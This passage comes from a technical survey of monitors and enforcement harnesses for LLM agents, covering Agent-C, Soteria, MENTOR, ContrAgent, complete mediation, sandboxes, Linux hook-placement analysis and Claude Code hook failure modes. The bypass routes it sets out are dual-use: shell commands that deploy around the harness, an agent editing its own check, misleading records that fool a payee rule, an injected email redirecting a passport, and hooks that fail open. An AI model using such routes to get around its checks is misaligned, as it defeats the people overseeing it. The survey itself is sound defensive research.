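A rule that uses the history does better even on AgentDojo. Suppose two runs read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The payee in one run is a supplier from the transaction list, while the account number in the other appears only in the text of an email. The final call looks ordinary in both. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in a structured field. Compared with flagging all unapproved transfers, this rule reduced false alarms from 44.0%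 to 24.0% of 25 ordinary banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The share of unsafe behavior a monitor catches depends heavily on its rules. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe, the five general rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to a limit of monitoring tool calls, since many of the unsafe records are harmful only in their wording. But Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. They derived their rules from the benchmark's list of risks, and their rule language can match patterns in messages and results. Their rules may catch a smaller share of unsafe records when the risks haven't been listed in advance.

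ContrAgent also did well in a replay of AgentDojo, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% and caused one ordinary task to fail. This result is optimistic for two reasons. The rules took their list of legitimate recipients from each task's reference solution, which a monitor in everyday use would not have. The replay also counted an attack as stopped at the first refusal, whereas in Ray's live experiment a few attacks succeeded only when the gate was present.

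### Three ways to intervene in a live run

Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. A program reads the partial call and tests whether adding it to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C goes back, penalizes the rejected tokens, and makes the model choose different ones. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which companies with closed models do not fully provide. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and asks for another. In both cases the harness receives only calls that comply, because Agent-C rejects the others before the GATE state in the transition table.

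Soteria, the subject of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, starts earlier still. The model first writes a plan as a state machine, with the permitted calls listed for each state, and a program verifier examines every path through it. In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. The airline allows this within 24 hours of booking, but the agent must first confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. The verifier rejects a plan that omits this confirmation, and the model has to repair it. In Soteria's strict mode, the corrected plan then controls the run:

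1. In the state LOOKUP, the model asks for the reservation. The plan lists this call, so the harness runs it and moves to CHECK_FLOWN.
2. The model now tries to cancel the reservation. CHECK_FLOWN lists only the confirmation about flown segments, so the harness blocks the cancellation and returns an error that names the available call.
3. The model makes that call. The answer is that the customer has flown nothing, and the harness moves to CHECK_AGE.
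4. The model asks how old the booking is. It is 12 hours old, which is under the limit, so the plan reaches DO_CANCEL.
5. The model proposes the cancellation again. This time the plan lists it, and the harness runs it.

At step 2, the strict mode checks the proposed call only against a list of permitted calls, because the verifier has already checked the plan against the airline's rules. This is simple, but it also blocks harmless calls that are not on the list. If the customer asked about a second reservation just before the cancellation, the harness would block the lookup. He and colleagues therefore ran their benchmarks in a looser mode, in which the plan is only a guide and a separate monitor allows any call that breaks no rule.

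*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that follow company manuals, tells the agent which call to make instead of one that would break a rule. In the paper's example, the manual requires a distance check before any travel booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason and when no economy seat is available. MENTOR converts the rules about order into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines the results. At each point where the agent must choose, it marks which tools would break a rule, now or unavoidably later, and which would bring the task closer to completion. This resembles Gu and Zhu's calculation of which moves to refuse, but MENTOR also advises the agent on which moves to make.

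When the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago straight away, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the distance check for that route. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. When the agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason, a solver finds arguments that comply with the rules, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. If a model's token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can also prevent the model from writing forbidden tool names and make useful ones more likely.

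### Task success when a monitor refuses calls

The live experiments mostly found that agents completed more tasks with a monitor than without one.

| System | Agent and test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5, customer service | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, airline tasks | 52.0% | 88.0% |
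| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, file and terminal tasks | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| MENTOR | GPT-5.4 mini, airline tasks | 34% | 61% |
| MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, retail tasks | 23% | 26% |
| ContrAgent | Gemini 2.5 Flash, tasks the procedure permits | 91% | 90% |

The rows are not comparable because the papers define success differently. Agent-C and Soteria count a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. MENTOR requires the agent to succeed in all five attempts at a task.

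Part of Soteria's gain comes from this definition. On the file and terminal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without Soteria reached the intended result in 30.2% of cases but broke a rule in most of those cases. With Soteria, it reached the result in only 18.6%, always within the rules, so refusals reduced the number of finished tasks. But on the airline tasks, the share of finished tasks rose from 64% to 88%, so the plan helped the agent as well as restraining it.

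He and colleagues report no rule violations with Soteria across 207 tasks and four models. Violations are counted against the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should reach zero. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini still broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks because it sometimes departed from its plan. Planning also made these tasks about four times as expensive for that model. In a repetition with fewer planning attempts, its average success rate was 50.8%, close to the 48.0% of AgentSpec, an early system from 2025 in which developers write trigger-and-condition rules.

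Several results suggest that the advice a monitor gives when it refuses a call matters as much as the refusal. In one of Anand and colleagues' tasks, the user asks for a business-class flight that the manual forbids. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. A guard that uses a language model as a judge did worse on another task, refusing 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual.

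Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to the same rule violations with seven models, on artificial tasks with arithmetic tools. In the mild response, the harness blocked a forbidden call with a warning but ran it if the model repeated it, so the model could still break the rule. This raised the compliance score, a weighted share of the rules obeyed, for five of the models. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0.79 to 0.96. In the severe response, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule. This helped fewer models, and three scored lower than with no enforcement because an agent that has stopped can't correct its mistakes.

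ContrAgent's live test also included forbidden tasks. Across seven customer-service domains, the unguarded agent withheld a forbidden action in 32% of cases, and ContrAgent raised this to 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt achieved 94%, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64% because the model refused too often. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt withheld forbidden actions in only 45% of cases, while ContrAgent stayed at 98%. This is some of the best evidence that a check outside the model keeps working when the model changes.

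### Who writes the rules

A monitor can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong formula. The systems differ in who writes the rules and in how they turn tool names, requests and results into the facts the rules mention.

| System | Author of the rules | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues | The researchers | Keywords in tool names, patterns in text |
| Agent-C | Developers, possibly with a model's help | Tool results and database queries |
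| Soteria | A model, with corrections by people | Tool arguments and results |
| MENTOR | A group of models | Tool arguments and results, and a model that labels text |
| ContrAgent | A model, with review by people | Pattern matching and counters |
| AgentLTL | A program, from a correct example run | Recorded calls and results |

He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark checking the 24 to 41 formulas a model had drafted. They later found and corrected wrong and missing rules while auditing their results. A company would have to find such errors without a benchmark.

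MENTOR leaves this work to three model agents: one translates the manual, another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and an orchestrator settles disagreements. Their agreement is evidence that the formulas fit the manual, but not proof. The quality of the translating model made a large difference. In an office-operations domain, the small model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts at 64% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and at 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote them.

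### Who turns text into facts

An automaton reads *pass*, *deploy* or *approved*, and another program has to decide when each is true. A test run's exit code shows whether *pass* is true without interpretation, but other facts are available only as names or prose.

Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to assign tools to the five types of action, and the results matched careful hand labeling for 47 of 54 tool names. One early keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched unrelated Slack tools. With the same formulas, the false-alarm rate on AgentDojo ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across alternative classifications.

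Attackers can also influence the facts. The rule about known payees trusted any account that had appeared in what looked like a structured field, even inside a message from a stranger. When the researchers added one misleading line to the records, the rule accepted 94% of the banking transfers it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The same misleading lines all failed, and detection and false alarms did not change. The fix covers only this kind of deception and would not help if an attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

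In MENTOR, a language model supplies some of the facts. This labeler converts the user's request into fields, such as the route and whether the trip is urgent, and assigns each free-text result one of a few labels. If it labels the 700 km between Toronto and Chicago as "under 500 km", the automaton will correctly apply its rule to the wrong distance and forbid every flight on that route.

Anand and colleagues measured how much the results depend on the labeler by replacing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The figures are for one of their domains and count tasks in which the agent succeeded in all three attempts.

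| Labeler | Qwen3 as the agent | Gemma 4 as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for labeling | 68% | 60% |
| Five open models without that training | 2% to 7% | 5% to 9% |

On the stricter test of succeeding in all five attempts, Qwen3 without MENTOR passed 33% of these tasks. With a poor labeler, the formally exact monitor was thus worse than no monitor. In a retail domain the choice of labeler made much less difference, so a developer cannot assume that a labeler tested on one manual will work for another. The trained Qwen3-4B shows that a labeler can be small and inexpensive to run, but a guarantee that depends on its labels is only as reliable as those labels.

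### Events that the monitor does not receive

According to Ferrando, a monitor that always gives the right verdict exists if and only if any two histories that look the same to it require the same verdict. Removing details from events, or dropping events that seem unimportant, can break this condition. For example, if a rule requires an approval within the last six events, filtering out some of the events that followed an old approval can make it look recent.

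One of Ferrando's tests shows that monitors with incomplete information can allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. An agent obtains approvals through a local tool and sends incident reports through an MCP server, and each report needs an approval for the same incident. With complete events from both sources, the monitors stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the temporal monitor received events only from the MCP server, it had no record of any approval and blocked both safe reports.

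Here the missing events were approvals, so the monitor blocked actions it should have allowed. If the missing event is the consequential action itself, the monitor can't block it. Ferrando's proof that a check prevents unsafe effects therefore assumes that every effect passes through a point where the check can stop it.

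## Proving that no action goes around the check

Ferrando's assumption is premise 4, complete mediation, named in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) traces the reference monitor to a 1972 planning study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. Anderson's three requirements were that the monitor always runs, resists tampering and can be verified.

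A twenty-line hook script is easy to read, but an engineer also has to verify the harness code that calls it and anything else on the machine that can act without the harness. The script also has to be stored where the agent cannot write, because an agent with permission to edit files could otherwise edit its own check.

### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu compute a supervisor that is safe on a Petri net, which only models the agent's situation. Their transfer theorem gives conditions under which the running system is safe too.

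The running system includes the language model, the harness, the tools and the services they reach, with all their files and data. The net records only the facts that the rules need, such as how many approvals are unspent and whether an incident has frozen releases. Let x be a state of the running system and M a state of the net. M describes x if the facts recorded in M are true of x. The theorem has four assumptions:

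- **A1, matching start.** The net's first state M₀ describes the system's first state x₀.
- **A2, faithful steps.** Suppose M describes x and the system moves to x′. If the step is an action that the harness allowed, or an outside event that it recorded, the net makes the corresponding transition and its new state describes x′. If the step is internal, such as drafting text, M stays the same and describes x′ as well.
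- **A3, safe net states mean safe real states.** If M describes x and M is not a forbidden state, then x is safe, meaning that no unauthorized action has taken place.
- **A4, complete mediation.** Every step of the system is of one of the kinds in A2. This has two parts. (a) Every consequential action that the agent causes waits for the harness to allow it. (b) The harness authenticates every outside event and records it in the net.

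If A1 to A4 hold and the supervisor keeps the net out of its forbidden states, then every state the running system reaches is safe. The proof uses induction on the number of steps to show that after k steps, the net's state Mₖ describes the real state xₖ and is a state the supervised net can reach.

1. Before any step, A1 says that M₀ describes x₀, and the supervised net starts in M₀.
2. Suppose the claim holds after k steps. By A4, the next step is an allowed action, a recorded event or an internal step.
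3. If it is an action, the supervisor permitted it. If it is an event, the supervisor never blocks events of that kind. Either way, the net moves to another state that it can reach under supervision, and by A2 this state describes the new real state.
4. If the step is internal, the net's state does not change, and by A2 it still describes the real state.
5. A safe supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden state. So Mₖ is never forbidden, and by A3 the real state xₖ is always safe.

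Like the argument from the six premises, the proof holds whatever the language model writes. It is short because the assumptions already supply most of what it needs. Gu and Zhu show that each assumption is necessary by describing systems that violate only that one and reach an unsafe state. They give five cases because A4 has two parts.

| Violated assumption | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A1 | The net starts with an approval that no human gave, and the agent spends it. |
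| A2 | The harness mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging copy. |
| A3 | The list of forbidden states leaves out those in which a credential has leaked. |
| A4(a) | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell, and the harness never judges the call. |
| A4(b) | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the harness, which goes on allowing them. |

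An engineer establishes A1 and A3 when writing the net. A2 depends on the code that translates a proposed call into a transition. Gu and Zhu consider this code the part most prone to error in practice. A4 concerns everything outside the net, so studying the net cannot confirm it.

### Keeping actions behind the check

A coding agent usually has a shell, and a shell command can start other programs. If those programs can read a file containing the key to the deployment service, a test script could deploy a new version while the harness records only an approved call to `npm test`. A hook in the harness cannot stop this deployment, because the script sends the request directly to the service.

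To enforce A4(a), Gu and Zhu rely on a sandbox around the agent's commands and a credential broker, both outside the harness's loop. The broker is a trusted program, and only it holds the keys that the tools need. When the harness allows a deployment, the broker supplies the key. If a test script tries to deploy without the harness, either the sandbox blocks the connection or the service rejects the request because it has no valid key.

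The broker protects only services that require a credential, so local files and open network services still need the sandbox. Together, the two measures make the engineer's task much smaller, because a team can locate its deployment key even though nobody can list every program that might try to deploy.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, use isolation to let people make agreements with agents that they cannot inspect. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to a designated consulate. The agency's agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which has to provide the following:

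- The contract's tools are the agent's only channel to the world.
- The Airlock keeps whatever the contract places in its custody, here the passport and a payment of 300 euros that the agency receives on completion. The agent can ask a tool to send the passport, but the passport's contents never reach the agent, so it cannot pass them on in some other way.
- Both parties can confirm which software the Airlock is running before they sign. They do this by remote attestation, in which a machine provides evidence of the software it has loaded.

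Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the call, whatever the response. The Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the example, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the agent tries to obey. The agent cannot supply a valid proof because the statement is false, so the Airlock blocks the call without having to recognize the email as an attack.

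This guarantee assumes nothing about the agent, so a team can justify the isolation once and reuse it for any agent. But it depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the description of the booking tool left out a fee, the agent could correctly prove from that description that a payment stays within the budget and still overspend. In Gu and Zhu's terms, the isolation would satisfy A4, but the description would violate A2.

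### Events that begin outside the harness

No sandbox can enforce A4(b). An incident that freezes releases begins elsewhere in the company, and the harness cannot delay the incident while it updates its records. Gu and Zhu explain how the harness can detect an outside event, depending on the event's source.

| Event | How the harness learns of it |
|---|---|
| The response to an allowed call | The response returns to the harness, which made the call. |
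| A human decision, such as an approval | The decision takes effect only when the person enters it through the harness's own authenticated interface. |
| Anything else, such as an incident or the completion of a rollout | The source of the event has to report it over an authenticated channel. |

The design ensures that the harness receives responses and approvals, but the harness depends on other systems to report all other events. If an event arrives that the net does not allow at that point, the harness blocks further actions and asks a human, because its records may be wrong. An event that never arrives cannot trigger this stop. A late incident report does not trigger it either, because the net allows incidents at almost any time.

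The harness therefore has to receive reports of such events before it allows the next action. One solution is to query the incident system for a freeze just before each release, but a freeze might still begin between the answer and the release. A2 rules this out by requiring that an allowed action and its entry in the net take effect together, with no outside event in between. A2 also requires the harness to record an event only after it has happened. If the harness recorded an approval while the human was still reading the request, the agent could use an approval the human never gave.

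### Checking hook placement in the Linux kernel

A sandbox keeps the agent's programs from acting without the harness, but the harness itself can still contain a path that skips the check. Finding such paths in source code is an old problem. The kernel, the core of an operating system, carries out programs' requests, such as reading files and opening network connections. The Linux Security Modules framework (LSM) adds hooks throughout the Linux kernel, points where a separate module decides whether an operation may go ahead. Its developers placed the hooks by hand and could easily miss a place that needed one.

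Kernel designers could put all the checks at the system calls, the requests through which programs enter the kernel. Every operation that a program asks for passes through that boundary, so none would escape the checks. But a system call often identifies a file only by a name or number, which may refer to a different file by the time the kernel looks it up. A hook deeper in the kernel can examine the actual object that the kernel is about to use. At that depth, however, there is no single point that every operation passes through, so somebody has to show that the hooks cover every route. A check before an agent's tool call has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a check at the system calls.

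Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, turned the question into one about types. In a programming language, a type says what kind of data a variable holds, and a type qualifier adds a label to it. They used two labels, "unchecked" and "checked". The method works as follows:

1. Every variable that holds a protected object, such as a file or a network socket, starts as unchecked.
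2. Every function that reads or changes the contents of such an object accepts only a checked one.
3. Only a security hook turns an unchecked object into a checked one.
4. An analysis program, CQUAL, follows the objects from function to function without running the kernel. It reports a type error if an unchecked object can reach a function that requires a checked one.

The kernel was too large to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find the variables and function parameters, and wrote scripts to insert the labels. Because CQUAL could not change a variable's label partway through a function, the scripts introduced a new, checked variable after each hook and replaced all later uses of the old one.

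In four parts of Linux 2.4.9, the analysis reported 524 paths with type errors, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only set up an object or count how many parts of the kernel are using it, operations that need no permission. After the researchers identified such functions by hand and excluded them, 126 paths remained.

One of the real errors was in file locking. The kernel checked a file and then passed on the file's number instead of the checked file itself. A later function used the number to look up the file again, and a program could make the number refer to another file in the meantime. The program could then lock a file it had no permission to lock. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem, and later kernel versions fixed it. Tests with ordinary programs would probably have missed it, because the number normally refers to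 the same file both times.

The analysis also flagged operations that the kernel starts on its own. When a program crashes, for example, the kernel may save the program's memory to a file. It runs a check when it creates the file but not for each later write, although it would check every write made by a program. Aider's automatic test runs are a similar case in a harness.

Even if this method had found no errors, that would not have been a complete proof. The researchers left out global variables, which held fewer than 2% of the protected objects, and the analysis could wrongly treat an object as checked if the code had taken it from inside another object. An object may also have passed the wrong check. Deleting a file from a directory, for instance, requires permission to search the directory, to write to it and to delete that file. The researchers could represent each permission with its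 own label, but they first needed a list of the permissions each operation requires.

### Comparing runs and placing hooks automatically

*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) obtained such requirements from a running kernel. The paper assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an exception to the usual pattern was probably a mistake. A modified kernel logged every access to a protected object and every permission check. An analysis program then searched the logs for cases where accesses to the same kind of data had followed different checks.

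This produced several anomalies in Linux 2.4.16:

- An older version of the system call that sets a user's groups had no hook, although the newer version did.
- A program needed permission to choose which process receives a file's notifications, but it could reset the choice through another command without permission. It could also change the type of notification without permission.
- The kernel checked permission each time a program read a file in the ordinary way. If the program had mapped the file into its memory, it could go on reading after losing permission.

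The LSM developers fixed all of these except the last. They decided that a file must not be mapped into memory if every read of it needs a check.

The logging slowed a standard benchmark by only about 10%, but Edwards and colleagues recorded just one system call in twenty. The main weakness was that the logs could include only paths that the test programs took. The benchmark ran about a fifth of the kernel's code, so they added a security scanner, a kernel compilation, some everyday use and their own tests.

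*Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) describes TAHOE, a tool that determines where authorization hooks belong in a kernel. TAHOE takes a kernel without hooks and the source code of a security module. It works out which operations each hook authorizes and which operations each kernel function performs, and then matches them.

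TAHOE recognizes an operation by looking for handwritten code patterns. For example, removing a directory involves setting its size to zero and reducing its link count. The function that does this also searches the parent directory and writes to it, so it needs hooks for all three operations. One hook in the security module SELinux covers removing and searching, and another covers writing, so TAHOE places both before each call to the function.

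SELinux had 149 hooks at 248 places in the kernel. Ganapathy and colleagues tested TAHOE on 38 of these hooks and compared its results with the developers' placement, which earlier tools had helped to correct.

| Hooks | Places in SELinux | Places where TAHOE missed a hook | Places where TAHOE added an unnecessary hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 for files | 40 | 4 | 13 |
| 12 for network sockets | 12 | 0 | 4 |

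A missing hook leaves an operation unprotected, and an unnecessary one may refuse someone who has the right permission. One hook was missing because nobody had written the patterns for it yet. The other three were missing placements of a single hook that only updates the security module's own records. TAHOE did not classify that hook as authorizing anything.

All three methods require knowledge that the source code does not contain.

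| Method | What people have to supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type qualifiers | The protected types of data, the location of the hooks, and a list of harmless functions | Objects in global variables or taken from inside other objects |
| Comparison of logs | The protected types of data, hooks that are mostly right, and a varied set of programs to run | Code that those programs never run, and mistakes that are the same everywhere |
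| Automatic placement | The hooks' source code, a list of 504 operations, and about 100 code patterns | Operations that no pattern describes |

*Types and Abstract Interpretation for Authorization Hook Advice*, a later paper in this line of work, describes a type system that detects whether hooks prevent unwanted information flows, which goes beyond checking that a hook runs before each operation.

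### Building the check into the harness's types

A harness is much smaller than the Linux kernel, and its developers can design it so that it is easy to tell whether any action bypasses the check. The simplest approach is to send every tool run through one function, the dispatcher. This must include runs the harness starts itself, such as Aider's tests or the actions DARS-Agent repeats when it returns to an earlier branch.

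The labels "checked" and "unchecked" can then become ordinary types:

> check: ProposedCall → ApprovedCall or refusal
>
> run: ApprovedCall → result

The language model's output becomes a ProposedCall, and the dispatcher's `run` function accepts only an ApprovedCall. If only `check` can create an ApprovedCall, a programmer who forgets the check gets a compile error. Every time somebody changes the code, the compiler thus repeats the analysis that CQUAL performed. Actions that need different checks can have different types, such as ApprovedEdit and ApprovedDeployment, so that permission to edit cannot be used to start a deployment.

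The file-locking error shows that an ApprovedCall should hold the exact arguments that the check examined, and that `run` should use those instead of looking anything up again. The screen-control program that accompanies the harness *Metis* illustrates the difficulty. Before clicking, the program checks which application is in front, but the answer it uses may be up to 250 milliseconds old. If another application has come to the front since then, that application will receive the click. An ApprovedCall should also work only once, like an approval mark in Gu and Zhu's net.

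Types do not protect against code that avoids the dispatcher. The harness has ordinary functions that write files, start programs and open network connections, and any part of the program may be able to call them directly. An engineer has to find all such calls and confirm that only the dispatcher makes them. Some languages also let programmers force a conversion from one type to another. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in the kernel and wrote a script that marked every forced conversion as unchecked.

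Comparing logs would work even for a harness without public source code, such as Claude Code. A team could record the files written, programs started and connections opened on a test machine, and compare them with the harness's hook events. A program that started without a matching `PreToolUse` event would be a possible gap to investigate. As with the kernel, the comparison would cover only the tasks the team had tried.

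Finally, the harness should refuse calls it does not recognize. If a check lists forbidden tools and allows everything else, calls to a tool added in an upgrade go through until somebody updates the list. Gu and Zhu's harness is safer because it refuses any proposal it cannot match to a transition in the net. A missing transition then causes an unnecessary refusal, which a user will notice and report.

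### Counting the paths in a working system

Many safety checks for agents are software libraries that run inside the agent's own program. Other code in that program has the same privileges as the library, so it can skip the check, replace it or alter its answer. Son therefore moved the check into the kernel of an experimental operating system, Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox that cannot reach the kernel's memory, and they can affect the system only through functions the kernel provides. The function that carries out a tool call is private to the kernel, so agents have to call an outer function that runs the check. This serves much the same purpose as a type that only the check can create.

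The first version of Son's paper claimed that the system had 123 paths from agents to protected operations and that the check covered all of them. Son later rebuilt the program that counts the paths and withdrew the claim. The new count is 59 paths, of which the check covers 43.

| Type of path | Total | Checked | Read-only | Reaches nothing protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
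| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 remaining paths need no check because they only return descriptive information or do not reach anything protected. The other six are system calls that store, fetch or exchange data. These are gaps, and Son plans to add checks to them in a later version. Without the ten harmless paths, the check covers 43 of 49 paths, or about 88%. Son now claims complete mediation only for the sandboxed functions and the MCP tools.

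The correction shows that a claim of full coverage can be wrong even when the system was designed around complete mediation, as Son's was. A coverage percentage is also a poor measure of risk, since an agent needs only one unprotected path to get around the check.

Even the new count covers only the paths that Son listed. It excludes faults in the kernel and in the compiler that keeps sandboxed code isolated, either of which could open another path. It also excludes changes that occur between the check and the action while several agents are running. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, far more than a person can verify by reading, so Anderson's third requirement is hard to meet. Son relies on tests and a single entry point for each type of path. The Airlock has a smaller core because its proof checker is small, but its users also have to trust the rest of its software.

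Son's tests also show that complete mediation does not ensure correct verdicts. Every call in the tests went through the check, which includes a language model that judges whether a call is dangerous. On 101 sample calls, the check stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, the remaining rules stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls.

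### Several routes to the same effect

An agent can often produce the same effect in different ways. It can change a file with an editing tool, a shell command or a tool from an outside server, and a rule that covers one route may not cover the others. *Metis* sends all its registered tools through one permission gate and reports a test of five routes: a built-in tool for writing files, the shell, an alias (a second name for a tool), an MCP tool, and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin.

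Each route had one action that the gate should allow and one that it should refuse, and all ten decisions were correct. The test checked only the gate's decisions and never carried out the actions, so it shows that the gate decides consistently across these routes, but not that the harness always calls the gate before it acts. With one pair of handwritten cases per route, it also provides little evidence about other tools or arguments. A stronger test would run each action in a sandbox and examine what changed.

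Subagents add more routes. When Metis starts a subagent, it gives it a copy of the main agent's permission gate and only those tools that the main agent has and the subagent's role allows. The request that starts the subagent can restrict its tools further.

Another experiment removed both protections to see what they did.

| | Both protections | Neither protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action by the subagent | Blocked | Went ahead |
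| Tools visible that it should not have | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The experiment tested one case per condition and removed the gate and the reduced list together, so it cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. The list affects which tools the subagent's model is likely to propose, while the gate controls whether the harness runs the proposal. Leaving a tool off the list therefore doesn't prevent its use if the harness still runs it when the model outputs its name.

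Metis can also give a subagent a separate working copy of the project, so its edits do not affect the main one. The subagent still shares the computer, any credentials stored on it and the network connection. If its role includes shell access, it needs the same sandbox and credential broker as the main agent, because the gate checks only the command that starts a program and cannot control what the program does next.

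## When a check does not fire, or fires without stopping anything

Complete mediation sends every consequential action through a check, but it achieves nothing if that check is missing, broken or ignored. Premise 5 says that the check always fires and its refusal always binds. For a single tool call in Claude Code, seven conditions have to hold:

1. The harness emits the event.
2. The session has loaded the check.
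3. The check's filter matches the event.
4. The check starts.
5. The check finishes in time.
6. The harness can read the check's answer.
7. The harness acts on a refusal.

If one of the first three fails, no check runs, so there is usually no error message. Later failures are easier to notice because most leave a message in the session or its log.

### Checks that never run

In Claude Code, the model can end the conversation by calling the `EndConversation` tool. According to Anthropic's hooks reference of November 2026, calls to this tool don't trigger the events that normally fire before and after a tool runs. The six-state table has no row for this transition, because in that table the session ends only when the user exits. Rules about deployments are unaffected, since ending a conversation deploys nothing. But a developer who wants a final test run before every conversation ends can't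 enforce that with a check on tool calls.

File contents can also reach the model without a tool call. When a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the contents while it builds the prompt, so a check on the file-reading tool does not fire. The documented fix is a permission rule that denies reading the file, which also applies to @ mentions.

Even when the harness emits the event, the session may not have loaded the check. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from any settings file until the user confirms that they trust the folder. An unattended session skips this confirmation and treats the folder as trusted, so these hooks run. Hooks defined in a project's subagent files run only after a user has confirmed trust, even in an unattended session. A check in such a file may therefore work on a developer's laptop but be missing on a build server where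 nobody has confirmed trust.

Administrators also control which checks load. The setting `allowManagedHooksOnly` limits a session to the organization's own hooks and those from plugins it requires, so a deployment check in a project's settings stops loading. The setting `disableAllHooks` turns hooks off, but users cannot use it to turn off hooks that an administrator has installed. A rule that must hold for a whole company therefore belongs in the administrator's settings. The command `/hooks` lists the hooks a session has loaded.

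The filter, which Anthropic calls a matcher, limits a check to certain tools. Suppose a developer wants to check every tool from an MCP server named memory, whose tools have names such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`. The filter `mcp__memory` matches none of them because it contains only letters and underscores, so Claude Code compares it with the whole tool name. The filter `mcp__memory__.*` works because the `.*` makes Claude Code treat it as a pattern.

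Filters can also stop matching when the environment changes. On Windows without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, Claude Code runs commands through a tool named PowerShell instead of Bash, so a filter for Bash alone never matches. For an important check, it is safer to omit the filter and have the script check whether each call is relevant, although the script then runs more often.

### A guard script with a mistyped path

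Suppose the developer has saved the deployment check as `check-deploy.sh`, but the settings file says `check-deplyo.sh`. The agent edits auth.ts and proposes `npm run deploy` without running the tests. By default, the following happens:

1. The harness emits `PreToolUse`, and the check's filter, `Bash`, matches.
2. The harness tells the shell to run the script. The shell finds no such file and exits with a code such as 127.
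3. Claude Code treats this as a non-blocking error and displays a notice that includes "No such file or directory".
4. The call continues to the normal permission rules. If they allow deployments, the untested version goes live.

The developer can change this by setting `onFailure` to "block" for the check, which requires version 2.1.295 or later. The first two steps stay the same, but at the third the harness refuses the call and sends the model an error naming the failed check. Because the filter covers all shell commands, the harness also refuses `npm test` and even `ls`, which only lists files. The developer will probably notice the typo at the agent's first shell command.

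A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action is blocked. The table lists the outcomes Anthropic documents for a script that checks tool calls. "Continues" means the call goes on to the normal permission rules.

| How the check ends | Default | `onFailure` set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0, no output | Continues | Continues |
| Exit code 0, readable refusal | Blocked | Blocked |
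| Exit code 1, no readable verdict | Continues, with an error notice | Blocked |
| Exit code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The script is missing | Continues, with an error notice | Blocked |
| Timeout | Continues | Blocked |
| Exit code 0, malformed verdict | Continues, with an error notice | Blocked |
| Exit code 0, readable refusal after other text | Continues, without a notice | Continues, without a notice |

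It is easy to use exit code 1 by mistake, because Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure. A script that exits with 1 whenever it finds an untested edit would fire before every deployment but, by default, would not stop any of them.

By default, a script has ten minutes to check a tool call. If it takes longer, Claude Code cancels it and discards its output, and Anthropic warns developers not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". A developer can also run a check in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait. Such a check can't block anything, and `onFailure` has no effect on it.

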